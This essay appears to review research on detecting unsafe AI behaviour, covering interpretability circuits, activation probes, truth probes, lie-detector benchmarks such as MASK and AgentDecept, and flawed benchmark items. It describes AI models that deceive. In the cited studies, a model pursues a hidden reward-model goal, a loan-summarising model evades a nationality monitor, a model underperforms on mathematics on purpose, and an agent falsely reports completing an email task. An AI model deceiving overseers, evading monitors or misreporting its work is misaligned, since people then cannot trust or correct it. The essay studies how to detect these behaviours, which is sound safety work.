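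One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. By their account, researchers spent months identifying the components behind one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The disguised malware request is a better example of the danger, since that prompt was harmful and the method failed on it because it was unusual.

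This objection is strongest against anyone who offers a circuit as a complete account. Lindsey and colleagues claim only that their examples are "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. This can settle a specific question. For example, Claude could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by working out that the state is Texas, or by recalling a memorised connection between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which shows that the intermediate step affected the answer.

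A partial mechanism can also reveal a specific danger. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One bias favoured adding a rhyme about the task after a requested poem. Features representing these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant. In one example, suppressing the features lowered the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. Finding an unknown goal would be harder, because these researchers knew what they were looking for.

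Knowing how the name circuit worked also helped Wang and colleagues discover an exception. GPT-2 makes more mistakes when both names are repeated. They concede that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit.

Finding no problem in these circuits is little reassurance that a model is safe. If a team traced 100 prompts, gained insight into 25 and found nothing dangerous, a harmful mechanism could still be at work in any of the other 75. It could also be at work in the 25, since even a successful graph leaves out most of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method would quite probably miss important safety-relevant computation, and that failing to find a problem this way should only slightly reduce concern that a model is dangerous.

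## Do probes work on the borderline cases removed from their tests?

Researchers learn less from a probe than from a circuit, but a probe takes little enough compute to run on every conversation a model has. To train and test one, researchers need labelled examples, and they often remove those that are hard to label. Most published results therefore don't show how well probes work on borderline cases. Some recent studies have tested probes on harder cases, and in one of them the false-alarm rate was about ten times as high as on ordinary prompts.

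### How a linear probe works

While a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of activations for every token. In Llama 3.3 70B, the list has 8,192 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88.

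Training adjusts w and b so that scores are close to 1 for examples labelled positive and close to 0 for the others. A simpler method sets w to the average activations of the positive examples minus those of the negative examples. Since a conversation has many tokens, the probe also needs a way to combine them. It can average over all tokens, take the highest score, or learn how much weight to give each token, as an attention probe does.

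Researchers then test the probe on new labelled examples. They can calculate its AUROC without choosing a threshold, but anyone who uses the probe has to choose one, and a threshold that suits one set of texts may not suit another. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes that developers keep using after they update the model. Even harmless updates changed the false-alarm rate at the old threshold but hardly changed the AUROC, so a check based on AUROC missed most of the failures.

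Borderline cases can be missing from training as well as from tests. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a probe that predicts when a model controlling a robot is about to fail. By default, moments up to 20 steps before a failure count as positive, and moments more than 60 steps before it count as negative. Training leaves out the 40 steps in between, although a probe monitoring a robot would have to score those too.

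### High-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) describes probes built to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes used activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and were trained on about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o. The test texts came from six existing datasets, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

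GPT-4o also provided the labels. It rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and its confidence in that rating on the same scale. Texts rated 1 to 3 counted as low-stakes and those rated 8 to 10 as high-stakes. The researchers removed everything rated 4 to 7, along with texts on which GPT-4o had low confidence, from both the training and the test data. (For the test data, the paper gives the minimum confidence as 8 in one place and 6 in another.)

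On the remaining test texts, the best probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, it caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, a probe with these rates would catch 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such a probe should not work alone where false alarms affect users. They recommend it as a first filter that passes some conversations to a larger model, because it uses about a millionth of the compute of the language models it matched.

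These results do not directly show how well the probes work on the removed texts, and the paper does not report how many texts were removed. The researchers drew roughly 1,000 to 4,000 texts from each collection and ended up with 86 to 2,984 test texts. They also discarded texts to get equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes ones, so the difference does not show how many the filter removed.

Suppose it removed a fifth of each kind. At the same threshold, the detection rate on all texts could range from 34%, if the probe missed every removed high-stakes text, to 54%, if it caught them all. The false-alarm rate could range from 0.8% to 20.8%. It is proportionally more sensitive to the removed texts because it starts so low. If the probe flagged just one in ten of the removed low-stakes texts, the false-alarm rate would almost triple, to 2.8%.

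The probe probably does worse on the removed texts, for the same reason that dropping levels 4 to 7 raised the AUROC in the earlier severity example. But this is an inference, and it assumes that the removed texts have a correct label. In one removed training example, the speaker says that disclosing "the error" will protect their integrity but doesn't say what the error was. It could be a misprint in a newsletter or a wrong dose in a hospital. No detector could tell which from the text alone, so a wrong answer would not be a flaw in the probe. The answer might be obvious, however, from the rest of the conversation.

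### Did ambiguity make the probe worse?

McKenzie and colleagues could not test the probe on the texts they had removed, but the six collections differed in how often people agreed about the stakes. Two of the researchers rated each of about 20 texts per collection. They agreed on a rating of high or low for only 58% of texts in Aya Redteaming, a collection of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, compared with 78% to 85% in the others. Some of these prompts depended on cultural knowledge, such as a request for a funny story about sati, the historical practice of burning a widow on her husband's funeral pyre.

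The paper reports that the probe did worse on more ambiguous collections, but the evidence for this is weak. The probe's AUROC on Aya Redteaming was 0.90, only slightly below the average, and it beat every language model tested there except Llama 3.3 70B. On the mental health posts, where the raters agreed 85% of the time, the probe did worse than almost all the language models. It often raised false alarms on very short posts without context, such as "What's the schedule?". With six collections and so few rated texts in each, ambiguity could have affected the probe a lot or not at all.

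The ratings also show that the filter did not remove all the disputed texts. Two raters disagreed on about 22% of texts overall, even though the texts apparently came from the filtered collections. The filter removed texts that were unclear to GPT-4o, which are not always the ones people disagree about. The raters agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other. McKenzie and colleagues take this as support for GPT-4o's labels, but acknowledge that their probes may have learned to detect what GPT-4o labels high-stakes rather than a broader concept of high stakes.

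Labels from GPT-4o would not be enough to show whether probes work on the removed texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares labels from 13 language models with those of human annotators. For each text, it checks whether two people agreed, then measures how well the models matched a third. In the studies where people were more consistent, the models' average agreement with the third person was about 0.89 on texts the first two had agreed on and 0.66 on the rest. Much of the difference probably comes from the texts, since a person would also find it harder to predict the third annotator's label when the first two disagreed. Still, a probe that disagreed with GPT-4o on one of these disputed texts could easily be right.

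The removal of borderline cases also matters for the proposed two-stage system, in which a language model reviews the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median. In use, many of these conversations would probably be borderline. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining the probe with a language model often worked better than using either alone, but they tested the combination only on texts that GPT-4o had rated with confidence.

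They did examine some difficult cases by hand, using about 100 prompts written to mislead the probe. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous request, as did putting the request after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona. Most of these prompts would be easy for a person to judge, so removing ambiguous texts does not remove everything that is hard for the probe.

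### True, false or neither

Research on truth probes has also concentrated on clear cases, but more openly. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models represent truth in the same way across different subjects. They restricted their main datasets to simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". If a probe had failed on difficult statements, they could not have told whether the model lacked a representation of truth or just the relevant knowledge.

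They applied this rule carefully. One of them, a Spanish speaker, deleted words with several good English equivalents from a list of translations. They listed only large cities in widely recognised countries, and no two cities could share a name. Even so, one example statement is "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", which Russia has disputed since it annexed Crimea in 2014.

Within this scope, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations in the two larger models. Moving the activations in the direction a probe had found could also make the model treat false statements as true.

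Marks and Tegmark also tested their probes on more varied "uncurated" statements, but these had been filtered too. One source was CommonClaim, a collection of statements that people had labelled true, false or neither. Marks and Tegmark kept only the statements that labellers agreed were true or false. This did not remove every doubtful case. "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" stayed in as a true statement, although tomatoes are often classed as vegetables in cooking.

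Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that with uncontroversial statements they can't distinguish truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed. A probe for either property would give the right answer for "Paris is in France". Telling the two properties apart requires statements such as "Goldfish have a three-second memory", which is widely believed but false.

Marks and Tegmark's data show how a narrow dataset can hide whether a probe has learned truth or something that correlates with it. Among their statements about cities, those to which LLaMA-2-70B assigned higher probability were usually true, with a correlation of 0.85. For negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the correlation was −0.63. A probe trained only on statements without negation could therefore have learned which places are closely associated rather than which statements are true. When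 Marks and Tegmark added the negated statements to the training data, the probes became more accurate on other datasets. The added statements were as unambiguous as the originals, so a dataset can become more informative without including borderline cases.

### Statements about places that don't exist

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested truth probes on statements that a model has no basis for calling true or false. They wrote statements about invented cities, countries, medicines, diseases and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They mixed these with true and false statements in three datasets, which covered city locations, the uses of medicines, and word meanings. They compared several types of probe on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

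An ordinary truth probe scores every statement on a single scale from false to true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used conformal prediction to let such probes abstain. This technique uses labelled examples to determine which scores are typical of each label, then lists the labels compatible with a new statement's score. If the list contained only "true" or only "false", that was the probe's answer. Otherwise the answer counted as "neither".

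Many statements about invented things scored well within the range of the true statements or the false ones, so the probes often classified them as true or false with confidence. The approach would have worked if these statements had scored between the two groups. A test with only true and false statements could not have revealed this problem.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a three-way probe called sAwMIL. It combines three linear probes, each separating one kind of statement (true, false or "neither") from the other two, and converts their scores into probabilities that add up to one. It also uses every token, whereas most truth probes use only the last. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" becomes true or false only at the word "Latvia". Training first scores tokens by how well they distinguish one kind of statement from the others, then fits an ordinary linear classifier to the highest-scoring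 tokens in the part that completes the claim. Conformal prediction again identifies the plausible labels for each statement.

The three-way probe did substantially better than the two-way ones, both on new statements about the same subject and on other subjects. But only the three-way probe had been trained on statements about invented things. A simpler three-way classifier that used only the last token did about as well as sAwMIL on the subject it was trained on, so much of the improvement probably came from adding the third label. sAwMIL's main advantages were that it transferred better to other subjects and remained accurate when applied to every token.

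It is also unclear what the third label represents. "Staakess" and "Marbate" are unfamiliar names, and a probe might detect that unfamiliarity rather than anything about truth. One could test this with true statements about real villages that the model has never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented statements need further validation, and suggest using statements about events after a model's training or statements that people are uncertain about.

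They too chose simple statements on purpose, calling this "a construct-validity choice", because testing whether a probe detects truth required statements whose truth did not depend on context. Their "neither" statements are therefore clear cases of a third kind. A statement about an invented city clearly has no truth value, whereas people disagree about whether a tomato is a vegetable. The results show that two-way probes can fail outside the cases they were built for, but they don't show how either kind of probe handles disputed statements. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the probabilities from such three-way probes as degrees of support for a statement. That may suit disputed statements better, though the probes still learn from examples with one of three fixed labels.

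### Tests on harder cases

Companies that use probes to monitor real conversations have more reason to test them on difficult cases. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look much like ordinary security work. They included harmless questions that resemble these requests, such as one asking how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The table compares the attention-based probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given the same prompts to classify.

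| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on longer harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks that emerge over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe raised almost ten times as many false alarms on harmless security questions as on ordinary prompts, and 16 times as many on the longer conversations. The language model raised even more, so this weakness was not specific to probes. But the probe missed about twice as many attacks as the language model when the attacks started innocently and became malicious over several turns.

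Kramár and colleagues trained the probe on some of these harder cases, so a probe trained without them might do worse. They chose the probe's threshold using only ordinary prompts and plain attacks, and they cared much more about false alarms on ordinary prompts, which are far more common. A 7% false-alarm rate among security questions may be acceptable to a company if few users ask them, but it is a nuisance for someone working in computer security.

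The DeepMind probe for harmful intent described earlier did well even on such lookalikes. But both tests used cases with a settled answer. Experts had labeled the short security questions harmless, for example. Neither test measured how well a probe handles questions that experts disagree about.

Results from real traffic often don't show how accurate a probe is. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe monitoring a month of traffic to one of Anthropic's models sent about 5.5% of it to a second classifier, and that the whole system flagged 0.05%. These figures don't show how many decisions on borderline conversations were right.

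Other probes have failed on ordinary conversations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests ten probes meant to detect whether a model thinks it is being evaluated. Four, built from pairs of contrasting examples, scored below chance on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, although one of the four had an AUROC of 0.931 on a benchmark of reasoning problems. The best of the ten had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. These failures may be due more to unfamiliar kinds of text than to borderline cases, but a test on contrasting pairs would not have revealed them.

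*CG-Probes* (2026), a medical study, comes closest to testing probes on borderline cases. It evaluates them on 200 patient messages, 90 of them real, which two oncologists graded independently on three scales. On the scale for topic sensitivity, the oncologists disagreed about 101 messages, and in 100 of these they differed on whether an urgent physical symptom made the topic highly sensitive. They agreed on a rule that such a symptom did not, and dropped only the one message they could not resolve. Removing every disputed message would have eliminated half the set, including a whole category of urgent messages.

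On another scale, the probe's agreement with the oncologists' grades was 0.65 for real messages and 0.63 for synthetic ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The oncologists' agreement with each other was 0.78, so the probe was not far below what one could reasonably expect. The researchers note that they chose the version of the probe that did best on the real messages, which makes its score there somewhat too high. They do not report the probe's results separately for messages the oncologists disagreed about.

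### The case for starting with clear cases

Medical researchers have long had a good argument for testing on clear cases first. *The architecture of diagnostic research* (Sackett, 2002) describes a first phase that compares clearly sick people with clearly healthy ones. This phase is quick and cheap, and it can rule out a useless test before anyone pays for a larger study. A later phase examines patients whom doctors suspect of having the disease but have not diagnosed.

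Sackett's example is a blood test for a weakness of the heart's left ventricle. An early study found no overlap between the results of patients and those of healthy people, and a second, which compared severe cases with healthy people, was also very encouraging. Another team then tried the test on 126 patients whom family doctors had referred with suspected heart failure, about a third of whom had the condition. The test did much worse, and the researchers concluded that routine use would probably not improve diagnosis. Sackett sees no harm in the early studies as long as nobody treats their results as evidence that a test is useful in ordinary practice.

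A probe that can't separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" isn't worth trying on disputed claims. If it succeeds, the model's activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of statement. Marks and Tegmark mainly wanted to know whether such information was there, so restricting their data to clear cases suited their purpose. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also needed clear cases to show that there is a third kind of statement that two-way probes can't handle.

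Researchers sometimes exclude cases because they fall outside the definition of the property being tested. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) filters its data for an honesty probe so that the probe detects dishonesty and not factual mistakes. A model that gives a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one isn't lying, so counting that answer as a lie would make the test worse.

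A good result on clear cases justifies further work on a probe, and testing on such cases can help researchers discard designs that don't work. But researchers can't use that result to determine what share of harmful conversations the probe will catch, or which threshold will keep false alarms at 1%. McKenzie and colleagues' results are a good reason to try their probe as a first filter, but its detection rate in use is still unknown. To measure it, a company could take a random sample of the conversations it wants to monitor and have several people label them without seeing the probe's scores. It should report the disputed conversations separately, because a probe that flags most of them may be useful as a first filter even if nobody can say which of those flags are correct.

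## Can a deception detector be tested on clear-cut lies alone?

With enough context, people can often tell whether a conversation is high-stakes. Telling whether a model is deceiving someone is harder, because that depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve, and a transcript shows neither directly. Researchers therefore test deception detectors on lies that seem clear-cut. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that many of these examples are less clear than they look, and that researchers lack good examples of the kind of deception that would be most dangerous.

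### What makes a lie hard to label

The three Google DeepMind researchers focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test because it expects a poor result to get it released. The researchers set aside simpler misleading behaviour, such as flattery, because developers can measure it in a model's answers and train against it. But a strategic deceiver might fool the people doing the measuring. To test a detector of strategic deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

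One difficulty is that misleading behaviour may be a reflex, as when an opossum plays dead. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, and the monitor did not notice. The model may have planned this, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say only further experiments could tell. One could tell the model that the monitor is off and see whether it starts to mention nationality.

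Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is trying to deceive. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The President has heard about a breach and asks whether the documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and described its own "ramrod straight" posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label this answer a lie because it contradicts the facts in the prompt, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was trying to fool anyone. They asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, and the larger and newer models mostly found MASK's prompts unconvincing. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. However, these questions may have made the models notice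 signs of a test that they would otherwise have ignored, so the answers don't show how Gemini interpreted the scene while playing the agent.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Alibaba's model Qwen. A researcher might label Gemini's later claims to be Qwen as lies. But Gemini kept the false identity until the researchers questioned it at length with convincing evidence or used prompts that resembled jailbreaks. The sentence "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always ended a MASK role, and it also worked when Gemini had been told to "pretend" to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its claims were mistaken but honest. They reject the possibility that Gemini was only obeying its instructions, because "pretend" did not have the same effect.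 But an obedient model might also stop pretending more readily than it would drop an identity it was simply given.

### How MASK decides that a model lied

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure lying separately from ignorance. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate it. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the proposition neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no question. Another language model works out what each response implies about the proposition. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and a pressured answer that contradicts this belief counts as a lie. When the prompt itself supplies the facts, as in the White House example, the researchers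 skip the neutral questions.

Some responses fit neither category. The model may avoid the question under pressure, or its answers to neutral prompts may be inconsistent or show that it doesn't know. Ren and colleagues record these cases separately from lies but keep them in the total. Because the honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, each unclear case raises the score as much as an honest answer does. The last column of this table, calculated from their results, excludes the unclear cases.

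| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honesty score | Lies among clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 49% |

The two large models have nearly the same honesty score, although Claude gave more than twice as many honest answers. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B has the best score of any model tested, probably because it often has no stable belief to contradict. Leaving out all the unclear cases is not a good solution either, because a model that declines to answer under pressure has avoided lying. Ren and colleagues' main finding was that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores (a correlation of −0.60). When they excluded only the cases without a belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. It disappeared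 on a stricter measure, which counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts.

The lie rates also depend on how Ren and colleagues chose the prompts. During filtering, they removed or rewrote prompts that failed to get a dishonest answer from an AI, so the rates describe prompts already known to make some model answer dishonestly.

MASK's labels cause more trouble when researchers use them to test a detector. In one example, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know about rodents there. The model admits that they do, then invents a claim that the problem is completely separate from the sanctuary. MASK labels the response honest because the proposition being tested concerns only what the staff know. If a detector flagged the invention, that would count as a false alarm. Smith and colleagues found many such cases by having a language model read the full transcripts. They consider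 the problem less serious for MASK's original purpose, since the benchmark would probably still show differences between models.

### Labels from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning includes a plan to mislead the user, the "deceptive" label is about as certain as it can be, and Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. But if a case counts as deceptive only when the written reasoning includes such a plan, any unwritten deception ends up among the honest examples.

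Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, and that the deception is explicit in the reasoning of 60 of them. Detector A flags only those 60, and detector B flags all 100. If researchers label the transcripts from the reasoning alone, A scores perfectly, while B appears to raise 40 false alarms on 940 supposedly honest transcripts, a rate of 4.3%. But A misses 40 of the 100 deceptive transcripts, while B catches them all. A might only be searching for words like "mislead". Excluding the 40 transcripts without explicit deception in their reasoning would at least stop the test from penalising B, but researchers would first have to identify them.

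This part of the argument follows from how the labels are assigned, so it needs no experiment. How much it matters depends on how often models deceive without writing it down. Smith and colleagues cite work showing that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but that work does not show that models leave out deceptive plans. They also acknowledge that the most sophisticated deception known in 2025 relied on written reasoning, and that models were much less capable without it. However, researchers who look for deception by reading the reasoning will miss any that isn't written there, so this observation is weak evidence that unwritten deception is rare.

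Smith and colleagues expect that future models may be able to plan more without writing anything, may write in code, or may reason in activations instead of words. Some of this has begun to happen. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites models' growing abilities when they don't write out their reasoning, and several incidents in which developers accidentally put training pressure on the written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. Both developments make it riskier to assume that written reasoning will always reveal a strategic deception, though neither shows that a model has already carried one out without writing about it.

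### Do role-playing models believe what they say?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and used truth probes to score false statements that each character would have believed. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light waves travel through an invisible "luminiferous aether". On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones.

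Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of these false beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers attributed such a claim to the model and then objected that many experts disagreed, it defended the claim 14% of the time. Instructions alone also changed the model's statements much more than its truth scores. More thorough character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. It raised the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28.

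These results suggest that a model playing a part usually still represents its lines as false, so calling them known falsehoods seems reasonable. They don't show that the model is trying to make anyone believe those lines. The results also suggest that the same sentence could be an act in one model and closer to a belief in another, depending on how each was trained. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track how plausible or coherent a statement is. Their tests used claims about the world, so the results may not apply to a model's beliefs about its own identity, as in the Qwen case.

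### What a truth probe reads when a model lies

A probe can score perfectly on honest answers without measuring truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to report the value correctly to an ally and give a rival the opposite value. With an ally, the true value always matches the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could therefore have learned either one, and testing it on more of these conversations could not reveal which.

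When a model talks to a rival, the answer it is required to give is the opposite of the true value. Jayabahu used rewards to train versions of Gemma 2 9B until they lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked them almost perfectly in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The true value was therefore still there, and the first probe's failure doesn't show that the models had learned to hide it. In another experiment, two probes for Llama 3.1 8B were perfectly accurate with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

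The second Gemma probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the added lies may not account for all of the improvement. Because the prompt stated the secret value, the probe may have read a stored copy of it. The experiment still gives a strong reason to include deceptive cases when training and testing a probe, but it cannot show which deceptive cases would be enough outside a game where every label is known.

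### Comparing reports with actions

Checking what a model says against what it did is one way to avoid questions about intent. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping, under pressure from conflicting orders, corrupted files or search limits. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A language model compared each report with the record of the run and voted three times on whether the report was materially misleading. Honestly reported failures did not count as deception.

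The deception rate excludes runs with unusable records or no clear verdict from the votes, but Zhang and colleagues report how many runs remain. For GPT-6 Astra, 405 of 477 runs had a verdict, and seven of those were deceptive, a rate of 1.7%. The rate across all 477 runs could be anywhere from 1.5%, if none of the other 72 was deceptive, to 16.6%, if all of them were. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a reported rate of 16.5% and only nine runs without a verdict, so its range is 16.1% to 18.0%. GPT-6 Astra probably did deceive less often, but its highest possible rate falls within Gemini's range.

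Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to detect explicit false claims. On real runs by Gemini, 37 with such claims and 295 without, its AUROC was 0.979. Its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold:

| False-alarm setting | False claims caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

The first figure is imprecise because there were so few positive cases, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 34%. The false-alarm settings also apply to single turns, and runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher.

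The test provides little evidence about strategic deception. A claim counted as false if it contradicted the record, even if Gemini had not yet seen the evidence against it, so some of the 37 cases may have been careless mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also replayed Gemini's transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that model's activations. The probe could therefore pick up signs of a false report in the text, but not anything that only Gemini's activations would have revealed.

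### Can researchers work around the problem?

Smith and colleagues consider several ways to make progress without clear examples of strategic deception. One is to detect known falsehoods, statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. These are easier to produce, and a detector for them would catch many deceptive plans, at least if someone asks the model the right questions. They call this approach promising but expect the same difficulties to return. A model may give wrong answers by reflex, it may be unclear whether lines it writes for a character count as falsehoods, and a prompt may still change what it believes.

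Hollinsworth and colleagues took this approach on a large scale. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model contradicted something already established in the conversation or generally known, then tested them on lies that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. In one test, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions, and the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But a language model had first rated each answer from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and the researchers kept only answers rated above 90 or below 10. Evasive and slanted answers are the most likely to score in between, so the AUROCs probably overstate how well the probes would do on all the models' answers.

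A definition based on belief also has to specify whose belief counts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight earlier probes it tested failed to flag such statements. Each of the eight also failed at least one of three tests designed to separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the model was told to give its answer in square brackets, but the correct sum appeared in round brackets and a wrong sum in square ones. A probe that had learned to recognise obedience would rate the wrong sum as more truthful. Von Klinski and colleagues built a probe that passed all three tests, but they too used only clear cases, keeping questions on which all three of their models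 plainly contradicted the facts when in character.

Another approach is to train models to deceive, so that researchers know what each model is hiding. Smith and colleagues were optimistic about this at first, but came to think that training might produce only a reflex, and that researchers would still have to check whether the model believed what they had tried to teach it. That check is harder if the model has also learned never to reveal the belief.

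In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on models with hidden goals, whose beliefs they had tried to verify. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that probes were ineffective in those tests. Their own probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for five of eight such models, but only 0.63 for one that was supposed to do badly at mathematics on purpose. They argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. They may well be right, but a low score could mean either that the probe missed a lie or that there was no lie to detect, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

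In the same test, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor had flagged after reading the model's reasoning, and only the honest denials that it had not flagged. They removed the reasoning before running the probe, so the probe did not need to see the admission to detect the lie. But the test left out lies that the reasoning did not reveal.

Detectors trained on simple lies might still work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but they argue that nobody can check this without examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would want evidence before delaying a release because of a detector's warning. Hollinsworth and colleagues report a somewhat encouraging result. Their probes, trained mostly on simple and artificial conversations, had an AUROC of up to 0.987 at detecting when an AI agent was secretly working on a second task. This setting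 was very different from the training data, but the researchers had told the agents to do the second task, so the agents may only have been following instructions.

Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that requires no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled models would play a game that rewards bluffing, and only one would have a lie detector. If the model with the detector won clearly more than half the games, the detector must have helped. It might have helped without detecting lies, for example by recognising the opponent's role, so researchers would need to repeat the test with other games. Bluffing in a game is also arguably role-play.

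## What happens to benchmark results when flawed items are removed?

Benchmark answer keys and automatic graders are sometimes wrong. Removing the flawed items usually raises scores, and part of the increase corrects for those errors. But the usual ways of finding flawed items also flag items that are only hard or ambiguous, and removing those can make models look better than they are.

### Flawed, ambiguous and hard items

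One benchmark item shows a fresco of the Annunciation by Fra Angelico and asks what kind of building it was made for. The answer key gives a royal palace, but Fra Angelico painted it for a convent in Florence. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found this flawed item in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, and correcting the key would fix it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describe an ambiguous item that asks which of two answers to a geometry problem is better, although both reach 37°, one in a short paragraph and the other in numbered steps. A hard item has a clear question and a correct key, but few models get it right.

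Strong models often disagree with the answer key on all of these items, so a filter based on their failures can't separate them. People who check items by hand have a similar problem, because a task they don't understand may be badly described or may require knowledge they lack.

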